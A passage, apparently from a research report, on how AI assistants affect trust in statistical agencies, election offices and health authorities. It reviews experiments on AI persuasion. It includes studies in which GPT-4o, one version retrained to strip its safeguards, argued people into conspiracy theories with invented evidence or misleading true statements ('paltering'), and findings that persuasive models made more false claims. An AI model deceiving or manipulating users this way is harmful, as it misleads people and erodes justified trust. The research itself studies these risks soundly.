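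A first estimate can be far from the truth even when the agency follows its method perfectly. In September 2025, BLS announced that tax records showed employment in March had probably been 911,000 lower than its survey-based estimate, and the final adjustment was only slightly smaller. The 911,000 difference equals about 76,000 fewer jobs added each month over the year to March. It was 0.6% of all jobs, compared with a typical adjustment of 0.2% over the previous decade. This is good evidence that the early figures had become less accurate. Falling response rates and the difficulty of estimating how many firms open and close may be part of the reason.

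The revision is poor evidence of rigging. William Beach, whom Trump appointed BLS commissioner in his first term, explained that the commissioner doesn't collect the numbers or see them until they are complete. The timing of earlier revisions is also evidence against a plot to help Democrats. In August 2024, less than three months before the presidential election, BLS announced a preliminary downward adjustment of 818,000 jobs, which embarrassed the Biden administration. Staff who wanted to help the administration would have had a strong motive to delay that announcement.

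The dismissal gives people some reason to watch later figures for unexplained changes of method or cancelled publications, but it does not make the May and June revisions suspect, because BLS published them before it. An assistant that answered only that the jobs figures were politically controversial would obscure this difference between the earlier and later figures.

If a user asked in August 2025 whether the jobs numbers were fake, a calibrated assistant would explain why the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had revised them and say that the president had offered no evidence of manipulation. It would add that the July figure was a first estimate, which might be off by more than 100,000 jobs in either direction. The user would then have reason to trust the agency's honesty more than the precision of its latest number. If asked about a later figure, the assistant should check whether BLS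 had announced any change in its methods.

### Voting information that nobody disputes

Assistants also make mistakes when officials and evidence agree. The law sets the deadline for registering to vote, so an assistant only has to find the current rule for the right place and report it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots conducted for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

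Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's own test, described earlier, measured whether election questions triggered a web search. A search that returned the last election's rules would pass that test but still mislead a voter.

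An error rate of 14% is more serious because voters often need several facts at once. If mistakes were independent, someone who asked about the registration deadline, the polling place and the identification rules would have a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.86³). Mistakes probably cluster in certain states or topics, which would make the risk lower for some voters and higher for others.

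If an assistant sends a voter to the wrong polling place, the voter may blame the election office, especially after hearing claims that officials turn people away on purpose. The mistake would then reduce trust in an office that had published the correct address. A good answer would name the state or county, give the date of the rule and link to the election office's page.

An assistant has good reason to defer to the election office about polling places, because the office sets them. But if the user asks whether the office counted the votes correctly, the office's assurance is only one piece of evidence, and the assistant should also look for audits, recounts and court rulings.

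## Experiments on trust in elections and health authorities

An assistant can give a user good evidence about a vote count without changing the user's opinion of the officials who counted. Several research teams have tested whether AI systems can change trust as well as belief, mostly in experiments about the 2024 US presidential election and Covid-19 vaccines.

Elections make a useful test because the evidence is strong and opinion is divided. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2024 Gallup poll in which 84% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were confident that the presidential votes would be accurate. Several investigations of the 2020 election had found no systematic fraud, so many Republicans would have been better calibrated if they had trusted the count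 more.

### The Caltech trial

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which was led from the California Institute of Technology. The experiment tested prebunking, or rebutting a false claim before people meet it in full. The polling firm YouGov recruited 5,432 registered US voters, who took part between 24 October and 4 November 2024.

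Participants first rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were in the count of their own ballot, their county's ballots and ballots nationwide. They also rated their agreement with false rumours about elections. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of two topics, errors in voter rolls or voting by non-citizens. About half the participants received AI-written rebuttals of two rumours on their topic. The others, the active placebo group, received AI-written material about making a plan to vote and about laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting.

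Everyone then read two short articles making the false claims. One described a lawsuit alleging that up to 11,000 non-citizens had registered to vote in Nevada. Another claimed that New Mexico's rolls contained thousands of dead, duplicate or impossibly old voters. Participants answered the questions again immediately afterwards. Between 11 and 15 November, after Donald Trump had won, 4,385 of them (81%) answered once more.

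Most people received their material from a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and followed a script. One component classified each message, for example as an answer, a question or a disagreement. A second decided whether to move to the next step, and a third wrote the reply. The chatbot used the same rebuttals as the articles, plus facts from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which published guidance on election security. So the trial tested an assistant that relied partly on an official source that was right about the subject.

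The table shows how much the rebuttals changed each rating compared with the placebo. The follow-up came one to three weeks later, depending on when the person first took part.

| Rating (0 to 10) | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour on the person's own topic | −0.320 | −0.200 |
| Belief in the rumour on the other topic | −0.480 | −0.436 |
| Confidence in the national count | +0.163 | +0.077 (not significant) |
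| Confidence in the county count | +0.044 (not significant) | −0.067 (not significant) |
| Confidence in the count of one's own ballot | +0.065 (not significant) | +0.007 (not significant) |

Part of the fall in belief came from protecting the treated group against the articles' influence. After reading the articles, the placebo group's agreement with the rumour rose slightly (by 0.19 points), while the treated group's fell slightly (by 0.13). The researchers did not correct the rumours for everyone afterwards, partly because the follow-up showed little sign that belief had risen broadly.

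The rebuttals raised confidence in the national count by a small amount compared with the gap between the parties. Republicans started at 5.8 and Democrats at 8.4. Confidence rose by 0.245 points among Republicans and by 0.111 among Democrats, but the increase among Democrats was not statistically significant.

The gain also looks fragile. Among the 37% of participants who passed both attention checks, it was 0.046 points and not statistically significant, although attentive people should have absorbed more of the material. These participants' belief in the rumours still fell by about as much as in the full sample. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a modest gain could easily have gone undetected in the smaller sample.

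#### Which institution people trusted more

Linegar and colleagues explain the lack of change in local confidence by the content of the rumours, which were about fraud large enough to swing a state or the country. Local confidence also had less room to rise, since the placebo group's average after the experiment was about 8.0 for their own ballot and 7.9 for their county, compared with 6.8 for the country. One alternative analysis in the appendix found a small but statistically significant gain of 0.074 points for people's own ballots, so the rebuttals may have had a slight local effect.

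States and counties run American elections, and no single office runs the national count. A person who trusts the count in their own county but not the national one therefore mostly distrusts offices they have never dealt with. The rebuttals probably changed people's general impression of those offices more than their judgement of any particular one.

The survey also included questions that the researchers describe as measuring confidence in government. The appendix reports two, about whether officials care what people think and whether people have a say in government. Both come from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The rebuttals had no clear effect on the answers to either question. These questions measure whether people feel represented more than whether they think the government is reliable, so the trial can't show whether trust in vote counts spreads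 to other public bodies.

#### Better judgement or more deference

The fall in belief in rumours on the other topic suggests that people learned something more general than two rebuttals. Linegar and colleagues interpret it as broader resistance to misinformation. But all the rumours were false, so the trial did not measure how well people could tell true claims from false ones. Their confidence in the national count rose, so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything. They might instead have become less willing to believe any criticism of election officials, even accurate criticism, which would produce the same results.

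An earlier experiment by the same team gives some evidence of better judgement. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written articles on 4,293 registered voters and asked about true election facts as well as false rumours. Belief in the rumours fell by about half a point out of 10, while confidence in the true facts rose. Better judgement would produce this pattern, but so would deference to election officials if the true facts all reflected well on them. Asking about a real failure, such as a county that sent out the wrong ballots, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

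### The winner effect

In the Caltech trial, the gain in confidence in the national count had shrunk from 0.163 points to 0.077 by the follow-up. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from about −0.06 to 0.21, which includes both zero and 0.163, so the data are consistent with the gain having disappeared or lasted in full.

Linegar and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the winner effect, in which people become more confident in an election after their side wins. Before the vote, Republicans were 0.18 points less confident in the national count than Democrats with the same initial confidence and similar characteristics. After Trump's victory, they were 0.82 points more confident. That one-point shift was six times as large as the immediate effect of the rebuttals.

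The winner effect is a clear example of trust changing for reasons other than reliability. The same kinds of offices had counted the votes by much the same methods, and who won is poor evidence of how accurately they counted. Some of the change in trust may still have been reasonable, because a Republican who expected Democrats to steal the election had just learned that they had not.

But the winner effect does not explain the fading very well. The treated and placebo groups learned the same result, so it could not by itself remove a difference between them. It could have hidden a difference by pushing many Republicans towards the top of the scale, or by making everyone's answers harder to predict, which would be consistent with the rise in the standard error from 0.039 to 0.070.

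In the team's earlier experiment, run before the election, confidence rose by 0.189 points at first, but the gain was no longer significant a week later. Nobody had won yet, so people may simply have forgotten what they read or returned to their usual view.

That earlier experiment also shows that a treatment can do better than a placebo without raising trust, because its rebuttals only limited a decline. After participants read the rumour articles, confidence in the national count fell from 6.62 to 6.25 in the placebo group and from 6.69 to 6.52 in the treated group.

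### Whether the chatbot added anything

The Caltech trial was poorly suited to comparing the chatbot with the article, because 4,808 people were assigned to the chatbot and only 624 to the article. In one analysis, the chatbot raised confidence in the national count by 0.16 points, while the article had an estimated effect of about zero. The interval for the article's effect runs from about −0.20 to 0.20, which includes the chatbot's result. The article lowered belief in the rumours by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 for the chatbot, but this difference falls just short of significance in a model that tests it directly.

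The main results include the roughly 31% of people assigned to the chatbot who sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded them, along with people who barely opened their articles, belief in the rumours fell by 0.463 points instead of 0.320, while the gain in confidence hardly changed (0.177). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people chose whether to engage, and slightly fewer did so in the treated group than in the placebo group. An organisation using such a chatbot can expect part of its audience not to engage with it, and an article costs less.

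The result may not apply to current assistants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A newer assistant might answer follow-up questions better or find evidence about the user's own county. It might also let the user draw it into a dispute that the Caltech script would have ended early.

### A longer course on elections

Stagnaro and colleagues found much larger effects with a longer programme. In the four days before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 871 Republicans to one of two online courses. The treatment course had about 24 modules on subjects such as the chain of custody for ballots and voting by non-citizens in 2020, and it rebutted false claims by both parties. The control course covered the three branches of government. Both groups had an incentive to learn the facts but not to change their beliefs.

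The treatment raised belief in the integrity of US elections by 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 14.7 points among people who started below the midpoint. Belief in the integrity of the 2020 election rose by 10.9 points. The effects were still present two weeks later, after the election. All the participants were Republicans, so any winner effect should have raised confidence in both groups. The difference between the groups remained, which is another reason to doubt that a winner effect explains the fading in the Caltech trial.

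Part of the change may have come from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted, since people who have just completed a course on election security can guess the expected answer. The control course also gave a favourable picture of government, which should have reduced this problem. Because the effect persisted, participants' wish to please the researchers is less likely to be the whole explanation. In the treatment group, but not the control group, people who scored higher on the final quiz changed their beliefs more. This suggests that learning the facts may have changed their minds, although the researchers did not randomly assign how much people learned.

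Both courses included an AI tutor that could explain the material, so the trial measured the effect of the facts but not the AI's contribution. Previous corrections had mostly failed to change broad beliefs about elections. Stagnaro and colleagues cite two experiments: fact-checking Trump's claims about the 2020 election did not raise Republicans' confidence, and debunking claims about Arizona's 2022 governor's race did not change wider beliefs about fraud. The amount of evidence and the time people spend on it may matter more than whether a chatbot delivers it.

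### Conversations about a person's own claims

A chatbot's main advantage over a course should be that it can respond to what a particular person believes. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested this in two experiments before the 2024 election, adapting a method from earlier AI dialogues about conspiracy theories. According to the abstract, the sample was 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud.

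Participants explained in their own words what they thought had happened in 2020. A language model summarised each participant's claim, and the participant rated their certainty about it from 0 to 100. In one treatment, GPT-4 Turbo tried to persuade participants with arguments tailored to their claim. In another, it also tailored the arguments to their values. A comparison group talked to a model instructed to call the claim false without giving counterevidence. In the second experiment, another comparison group debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

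Compared with the debate about pets, the conversation about the person's claim reduced certainty in that claim by 4.4 points. It also took 3.6 points off belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result. The pets group still rated that belief at about 80 out of 100 afterwards, so most people who discussed their own claim probably remained convinced too.

Evidence mattered more for the specific claim than for the wider belief that fraud had changed the result. In the second experiment, the tailored conversation reduced certainty in the claim by 4.6 points more than the bare denial did. For the wider belief, the difference was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

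These experiments measured belief about fraud, not trust in the offices that run elections. The closest measure of trust was a five-point item on whether votes would be counted fairly in 2024. The evidence-based conversation changed the answers by 0.08 points in the first experiment and by 0.10 points in the opposite direction in the second, and neither change was significant.

In the trial by Stagnaro and colleagues, by contrast, confidence in the 2024 election rose by 8.5 points out of 100, although the course never discussed that election. The course explained safeguards that apply to every election, which gives people more reason to trust the next count than a rebuttal of one story about 2020 does.

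More people dropped out of the tailored conversations. In the chat version of the first experiment, 15% of people left the evidence-based conversation and 7% left the bare denial. When Hopkins and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the effect on belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result stayed at 3.7 points in the first experiment and fell from 3.6 to 2.9 points in the second.

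The abstract also reports that the people who most strongly believed in fraud changed their minds the most. The supplementary analyses give this little support. In one set of models, the effect did not depend on initial belief, and in another it was slightly weaker among stronger believers in the first experiment. People with extreme scores tend to give less extreme answers the second time even without treatment, which could make their change look larger than it was.

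### The planned trial in Brazil

The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment designed to test such conversations outside survey websites, on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 national elections. People who are sceptical of electoral institutions have short conversations with an AI system. The system encourages them to reflect, consider other perspectives and think critically, but does not correct them. The outcomes are belief in conspiracy theories and trust in democratic processes. The project page gives the plan but no results.

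Brazil is a good place to measure trust in an institution because a national electoral court oversees its elections. A question about that court has a clearer target than one about ballots across the United States. But if only sceptics take part in a trial, a rise in trust could reflect either better judgement or a general push towards trust. The trial also cannot show how the same conversation affects people who already trust the authorities too much.

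### Health authorities

#### A vaccine assistant in Hong Kong

*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in a government directly. The study recruited 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused Covid-19 vaccines or had taken them only because they were required to. For five weeks, the intervention group studied one online module a week and talked to a chatbot called Auricle. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that explores a person's own doubts and reasons for change instead of lecturing them. The control group received weekly messages directing them to government web pages on similar subjects. Both groups took quizzes.

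Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the Hong Kong government to provide the best possible information about Covid-19 vaccines. The average rose from 41 to 56 in the intervention group and from 42 to 44 in the control group. The difference at the end of the programme was 11.5 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 23. The difference was 2.4 points after three months and 4.3 points after six, and neither was significant. Vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups at any point.

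It is hard to tell how much of the temporary gain came from the chatbot. The intervention group also had the modules, one of which presented the government's efforts during the pandemic, and a research assistant messaged and called participants in this group to encourage them to take part. The researchers report removing the "30% top outliers" from the outcomes. If that means 30% of the answers, removing them could have changed the results considerably.

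One participant said in an interview that they had thought the government promoted the vaccines too quickly, but that the programme's data on safety and side effects had reassured them. That would be a good reason to trust the government's information more. But the trial did not test whether people could tell accurate government statements from inaccurate ones. It also measured only trust in information, and a person could believe the government's safety data but still think the government had been wrong to require vaccination.

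The table puts four trials on a common scale from 0 to 100.

| Trial | Material | Trust or confidence in | Gain straight afterwards | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linegar and colleagues, 2026 paper | One conversation or set of articles | The national vote count | 1.6 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Linegar and colleagues, 2024 paper | One article | The national vote count | 1.9 | Not significant |
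| Stagnaro and colleagues | About 24 modules | US elections in general | 9.6 | Still present after two weeks |
| Li and colleagues | Five weekly modules of about an hour | The government's vaccine information | 11.5 | 4.3 after six months (not significant) |

The longer programmes had larger immediate effects, but their participants were all Republicans or vaccine-hesitant people, whose trust had more room to rise. The Caltech team's participants also read articles attacking the election just before they answered. Only a trial that randomly varied programme length could show how much the extra time mattered.

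#### The WHO's chatbot and vaccination intentions

In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) studied how people judge an institution that communicates with them through a chatbot. They analysed a survey of 416 Americans from early 2023. Respondents were told to use Florence, a chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) presents as a digital health worker, for at least five minutes and ask it three set questions about Covid-19 vaccines. They then rated the chatbot and the WHO.

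People who found Florence competent or caring also tended to think that the WHO listened to and tried to understand the public (standardised associations of 0.46 for competence and 0.38 for emotional connection). People who thought the WHO listened were also more willing to get a vaccine or booster (0.55).

These figures do not measure the effect of using Florence, because the survey had no comparison group and did not measure trust in the WHO before the conversation. Someone who already trusted the WHO could have rated its chatbot, its willingness to listen and vaccines favourably for that reason alone. A high rating for listening also does not show that the WHO is right about a vaccine. The sample was selective too, because the survey excluded people who almost never used chatbots and those who failed questions about Florence's answers or about which agency ran it.

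Worries about the chatbot's privacy and security may have affected some respondents' opinions of the WHO. People with more of these worries thought the WHO listened less if they felt that Covid-19 misinformation had little or average relevance to their lives, but there was no detectable link among those who considered it highly relevant. The difference was small, and distrust of the WHO could equally have caused the worries about its chatbot.

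Lan and colleagues also mention two randomised trials with outcomes closer to behaviour. In one, a chatbot that used a large language model raised people's intention to vaccinate against human papillomavirus (HPV) in the short term but had no lasting advantage over public-health materials. In the other, in Argentina, a two-way chatbot led more people to get a Covid-19 vaccine than a one-way reminder did. A chatbot may therefore help people act without changing their opinion of the health authority, for example by making appointments easier to arrange.

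### Accurate criticism and ordinary use

In the trust experiments, researchers designed the AI system or its material to support an institution or rebut claims against it. Hopkins and colleagues told their model to "very effectively persuade" users to stop believing that the 2020 election was fraudulent. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant about election fraud may get a balanced answer, a refusal or, as Timoneda found for some systems and topics, an answer that leans towards the user's own view. The experiments show how a model can affect trust when it is given instructions and prepared evidence, but people's usual assistants may affect it quite differently.

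The longest programme lasted five weeks, and most participants in the election studies used the material only once. A person who asks an assistant about public affairs every week for a year might gradually become more trusting or more sceptical, even if no single answer has a measurable effect. They might also learn that the assistant is unreliable and stop paying attention to it.

These results may not apply to courts, police forces or statistical agencies either. Much distrust of elections comes from factual claims about fraud that evidence can rebut. People often distrust a police force or a court because they think it treats them unfairly, and an assistant can't settle that complaint by citing a document. The revisions to the BLS jobs figures showed that some doubt about a statistical agency's early estimates is justified.

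The most important missing test is how people respond to accurate criticism of an institution. A well-calibrated user who learned of the missing October rents, for example, would trust the March rent figure less. A trial could randomly give participants either a sound official claim with the evidence for it or a mistaken one with an accurate account of the mistake. It should include people who already trust the institution highly, because they have the most to learn from its mistakes. Trust in the claim should rise in the first case and fall in the second. If it rose in both, the assistant would be teaching people to defer to the institution automatically.

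Such a trial would need a large sample. The Caltech team measured the immediate effect on confidence in the national count with a standard error of 0.039, using about 5,200 people. If half of a similar sample saw sound claims and half saw mistaken ones, the standard error of the difference between the two effects would be about twice as large, or 0.078. Suppose support for a sound claim raised trust by 0.163 points and accurate criticism of a mistaken one lowered it by the same amount. The difference would be about four standard errors, which the trial would almost certainly detect. If accurate criticism had no effect, the difference would be only about two standard errors, and the trial would miss it nearly half the time.

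## How AI persuasion strengthens or weakens suspicion of institutions

Conspiracy theories often allege secret plots by the people who run public institutions. Someone who believes that US officials arranged the September 11 attacks, or that health agencies hid the truth about Covid-19, has a reason to doubt whatever those officials or agencies say next, since anyone behind such a plot would deny it. An assistant that strengthens or weakens such a belief could therefore also change trust in the accused institution.

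Belief in one conspiracy theory is a poor measure of trust in institutions. A person can believe that the government covered up the truth about President Kennedy's assassination in 1963 and still rely on this month's jobs figures. Another person might stop believing that NASA faked the Moon landings but still distrust NASA. In the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, Republicans became less certain about fraud in the 2020 election, but their expectations of a fair count in 2024 did not detectably change.

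Some suspicion of institutions is justified. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with untreated syphilis in Alabama while misleading them about their condition. Someone who trusts public health officials a little less because of that history may be judging them accurately. Ideally, an assistant would reduce unfounded suspicion without reducing justified suspicion.

### The first conspiracy dialogues

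*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) challenged the assumption that a short conversation could not durably change a conspiracy believer's mind. Many researchers had assumed this, partly because believers distrust official sources and can explain away contrary evidence. In the study, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the participant's evidence. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

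Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was about the same two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, whereas most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had modest effects.

However, the average is weak evidence about any particular institution. According to *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), the most common topic was Kennedy's assassination, chosen by 15% of the sample, and only 8% chose a theory about health.

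### Which parts of the conversation mattered

The original result had several possible explanations. The model's evidence might have persuaded people, they might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or a patient, friendly conversation might have lowered their defences. The change might also have come from how the researchers measured belief. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. The first of its two experiments used GPT-4 and 1,290 American believers, whose confidence in their theory averaged 82 out of 100 at the start.

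| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The model informed people instead of trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Announced | Participants knew that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | The instructions presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
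| No facts | The model tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts had a significantly different effect from the original, with belief falling about two-thirds less. Two further versions changed how the researchers measured belief, and belief fell by about as much as before (13.3 and 10.3 points). The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the original effect, so apparent neutrality or friendliness may have made a contribution too small to detect.

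The second experiment tested the newer GPT-5.2 with 903 people. Belief in their theories fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the person's theory and 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation, so most of the effect did not depend on back-and-forth discussion. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated one. Most people still leaned towards their theory, and average belief after the full conversation was 66.

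The effect did not depend heavily on trust in AI either. The researchers pooled this experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added 2.1 points to the effect. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. The effect was also similar for people whose friends and family shared the theory.

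#### Official evidence for people who distrust officials

*Just the Facts* also analyses what the model wrote. Belief fell more when the model gave more evidence and reasoning, and when it referred more to credible sources and expert consensus. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy were not associated with larger falls. The researchers did not randomise these features separately, so the analysis can't show how much people were weighing evidence and how much they were deferring to experts.

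The distinction matters when the expert works for the accused institution. The model cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center, for a claim about the temperature of steel. A person who thought the government had planned the attacks could have dismissed the figure as part of the cover-up, but anyone who accepted it was relying on a government agency for at least that point. Participants did not rate their trust in such agencies, so it's unclear whether this reliance went any further.

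#### The same arguments from a human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's arguments worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments' effect didn't depend on people seeing the model as an impartial machine.

Ballot and colleagues found the opposite difference for theories about Covid-19. Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The same model, with the same instructions, wrote the replies for both groups. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which appeared to explain much of the difference.

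The researchers excluded 87 people from the human group who doubted that their partner was human, but made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. This weakens the comparison, because the people who remained in the human group may have been more trusting in general. Excluded and retained participants had similar ages, education and initial beliefs, but none of these measures how trusting someone is. Both experiments still count against the idea that chatbots persuade people because people defer to machines.

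### Persuading people to believe

A model that can argue people out of a suspicion might also argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in three studies, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each person to a conversation in which GPT-4o argued for or against the theory.

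The first study used a version of the model that researchers had retrained to remove almost all its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version but told it to argue only with accurate and truthful claims.

| Study | Participants | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
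|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| 2. Standard model | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3. Standard model told to be accurate | 818 | 4.8 | 11.2 |

In the first two studies, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. Its standard safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant in the first study discussed the theory that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. Their confidence in it rose from 49% to 99%, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power.

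The size of individual shifts also differed in ways the averages don't show. Small shifts were more common when the model argued for a theory, and very large shifts were more common when it argued against one. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. The model seems to have convinced many people that their theory might be true and convinced a smaller number to abandon theirs.

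The effect also varied by topic. Belief in theories about Covid-19 rose by 20.5 points when the model argued for them and fell by 17.5 when it argued against them. For theories about manipulated US elections, belief rose by 13.6 points, while the fall of 5.6 points was not statistically significant. Only 56 people discussed elections, so this is weak evidence that suspicion of election officials is easier to raise than to lower.

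These studies lack an active placebo, because no participants had a conversation about an unrelated topic. That matters less here than in most experiments, because similar people, randomly assigned to different conditions, moved in opposite directions from a starting point near the middle of the scale. A harder problem is that a conspiracy theory may be true. Some participants chose the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Experts and intelligence agencies have disagreed about that theory, so neither a rise nor a fall in belief is clearly a mistake.

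#### Wider suspicion and trust in the AI

These studies measured suspicion of institutions only indirectly, through a 15-item scale of general conspiracy belief. Its items describe broad kinds of plot, including secret wrongdoing by governments, rather than particular events. In the first study, scores rose after the model argued for a person's chosen theory and fell after the model argued against it. One conversation can therefore affect suspicion beyond the theory discussed. But the scale does not measure whether someone doubts a particular agency's figures or would follow its advice.

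Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. The first group also rated the model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more new information, but did not see the model as more biased. They may have liked having their suspicion confirmed, since they had chosen theories they found partly credible. Whatever the reason, their ratings of the AI would have been a poor guide to whether it was misleading them.

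#### Correcting the damage

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them. In a second conversation, a fresh copy of the model reviewed the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. Belief in the theory ended 5.8 points below its starting level in the first study and 3.2 points below in the second.

The conditions of this test favoured correction, which came within minutes, addressed everything the person had just read and followed an admission of deception. A user whose assistant misleads them at home is unlikely to receive such a correction. The quick reversal could mean that people respond to evidence whenever they see it, or that unsure people follow whichever argument they heard last. Measuring belief again some weeks later would help distinguish these explanations.

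#### What an instruction to be accurate can and can't do

In the third study, the instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.8 when the model argued for a conspiracy theory. The fall in belief when it argued against one did not change significantly. This was the only intervention in these studies that made the model less persuasive for conspiracy theories without making it less persuasive against them. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because they did not register the study separately in advance.

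Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model did not do what it was told. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to do so. It often began by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average rise in the other 85%, then:

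0.854x − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8

This gives an x of about 8. So when the model argued for the theory after being told to be accurate, it still raised belief about two-thirds as much as the unrestricted model had.

It could do this because true statements can mislead. In this study, an AI fact-checker gave the claims for the theories an accuracy score of 90 out of 100 and the claims against them 91. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues use "paltering" to mean creating a false impression with true statements, for instance by leaving out context. An assistant could tell a user that BLS cut its jobs estimates for May and June 2025 by 258,000 and that the president dismissed its commissioner the same day. A fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find no errors, but a user who didn't know that BLS revises its estimates every month might conclude that somebody had rigged them.

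### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Studies of political persuasion also suggest that factual claims account for most of the persuasive effect, and they raise a further concern about accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, draws on almost 77,000 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with a control group, and the August 2024 version moved it by 8.6 points.

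The researchers randomly varied the model's strategy. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many commentators fear, added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

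The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

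The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may make more mistakes. The result suggests that developers could make models more accurate without making them less persuasive. It also suggests that users don't penalise false claims, and a person who can't tell which claims are false may trust an institution less because of an accusation the model made up.

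The political results differ from the conspiracy results in two ways. In *Just the Facts*, halving the model's output did not weaken the effect, so making more claims does not always increase persuasion. In the political experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. For conspiracy beliefs, one message had an estimated 79% of a conversation's effect. This second difference may be because the conspiracy message answered the person's own reasons for believing, while everyone received the same political message.

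The effect of AI persuasion faded more for political opinions than for conspiracy beliefs. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their political opinions remained. This may be because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political issue but seldom hear detailed evidence against a conspiracy theory they believe.

#### Candidates in three countries

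*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*) applied the method to real elections. In the United States, chatbots argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the chatbots moved people a couple of percentage points towards the candidate they supported, a small effect but larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The chatbots were less persuasive when they did not use evidence.

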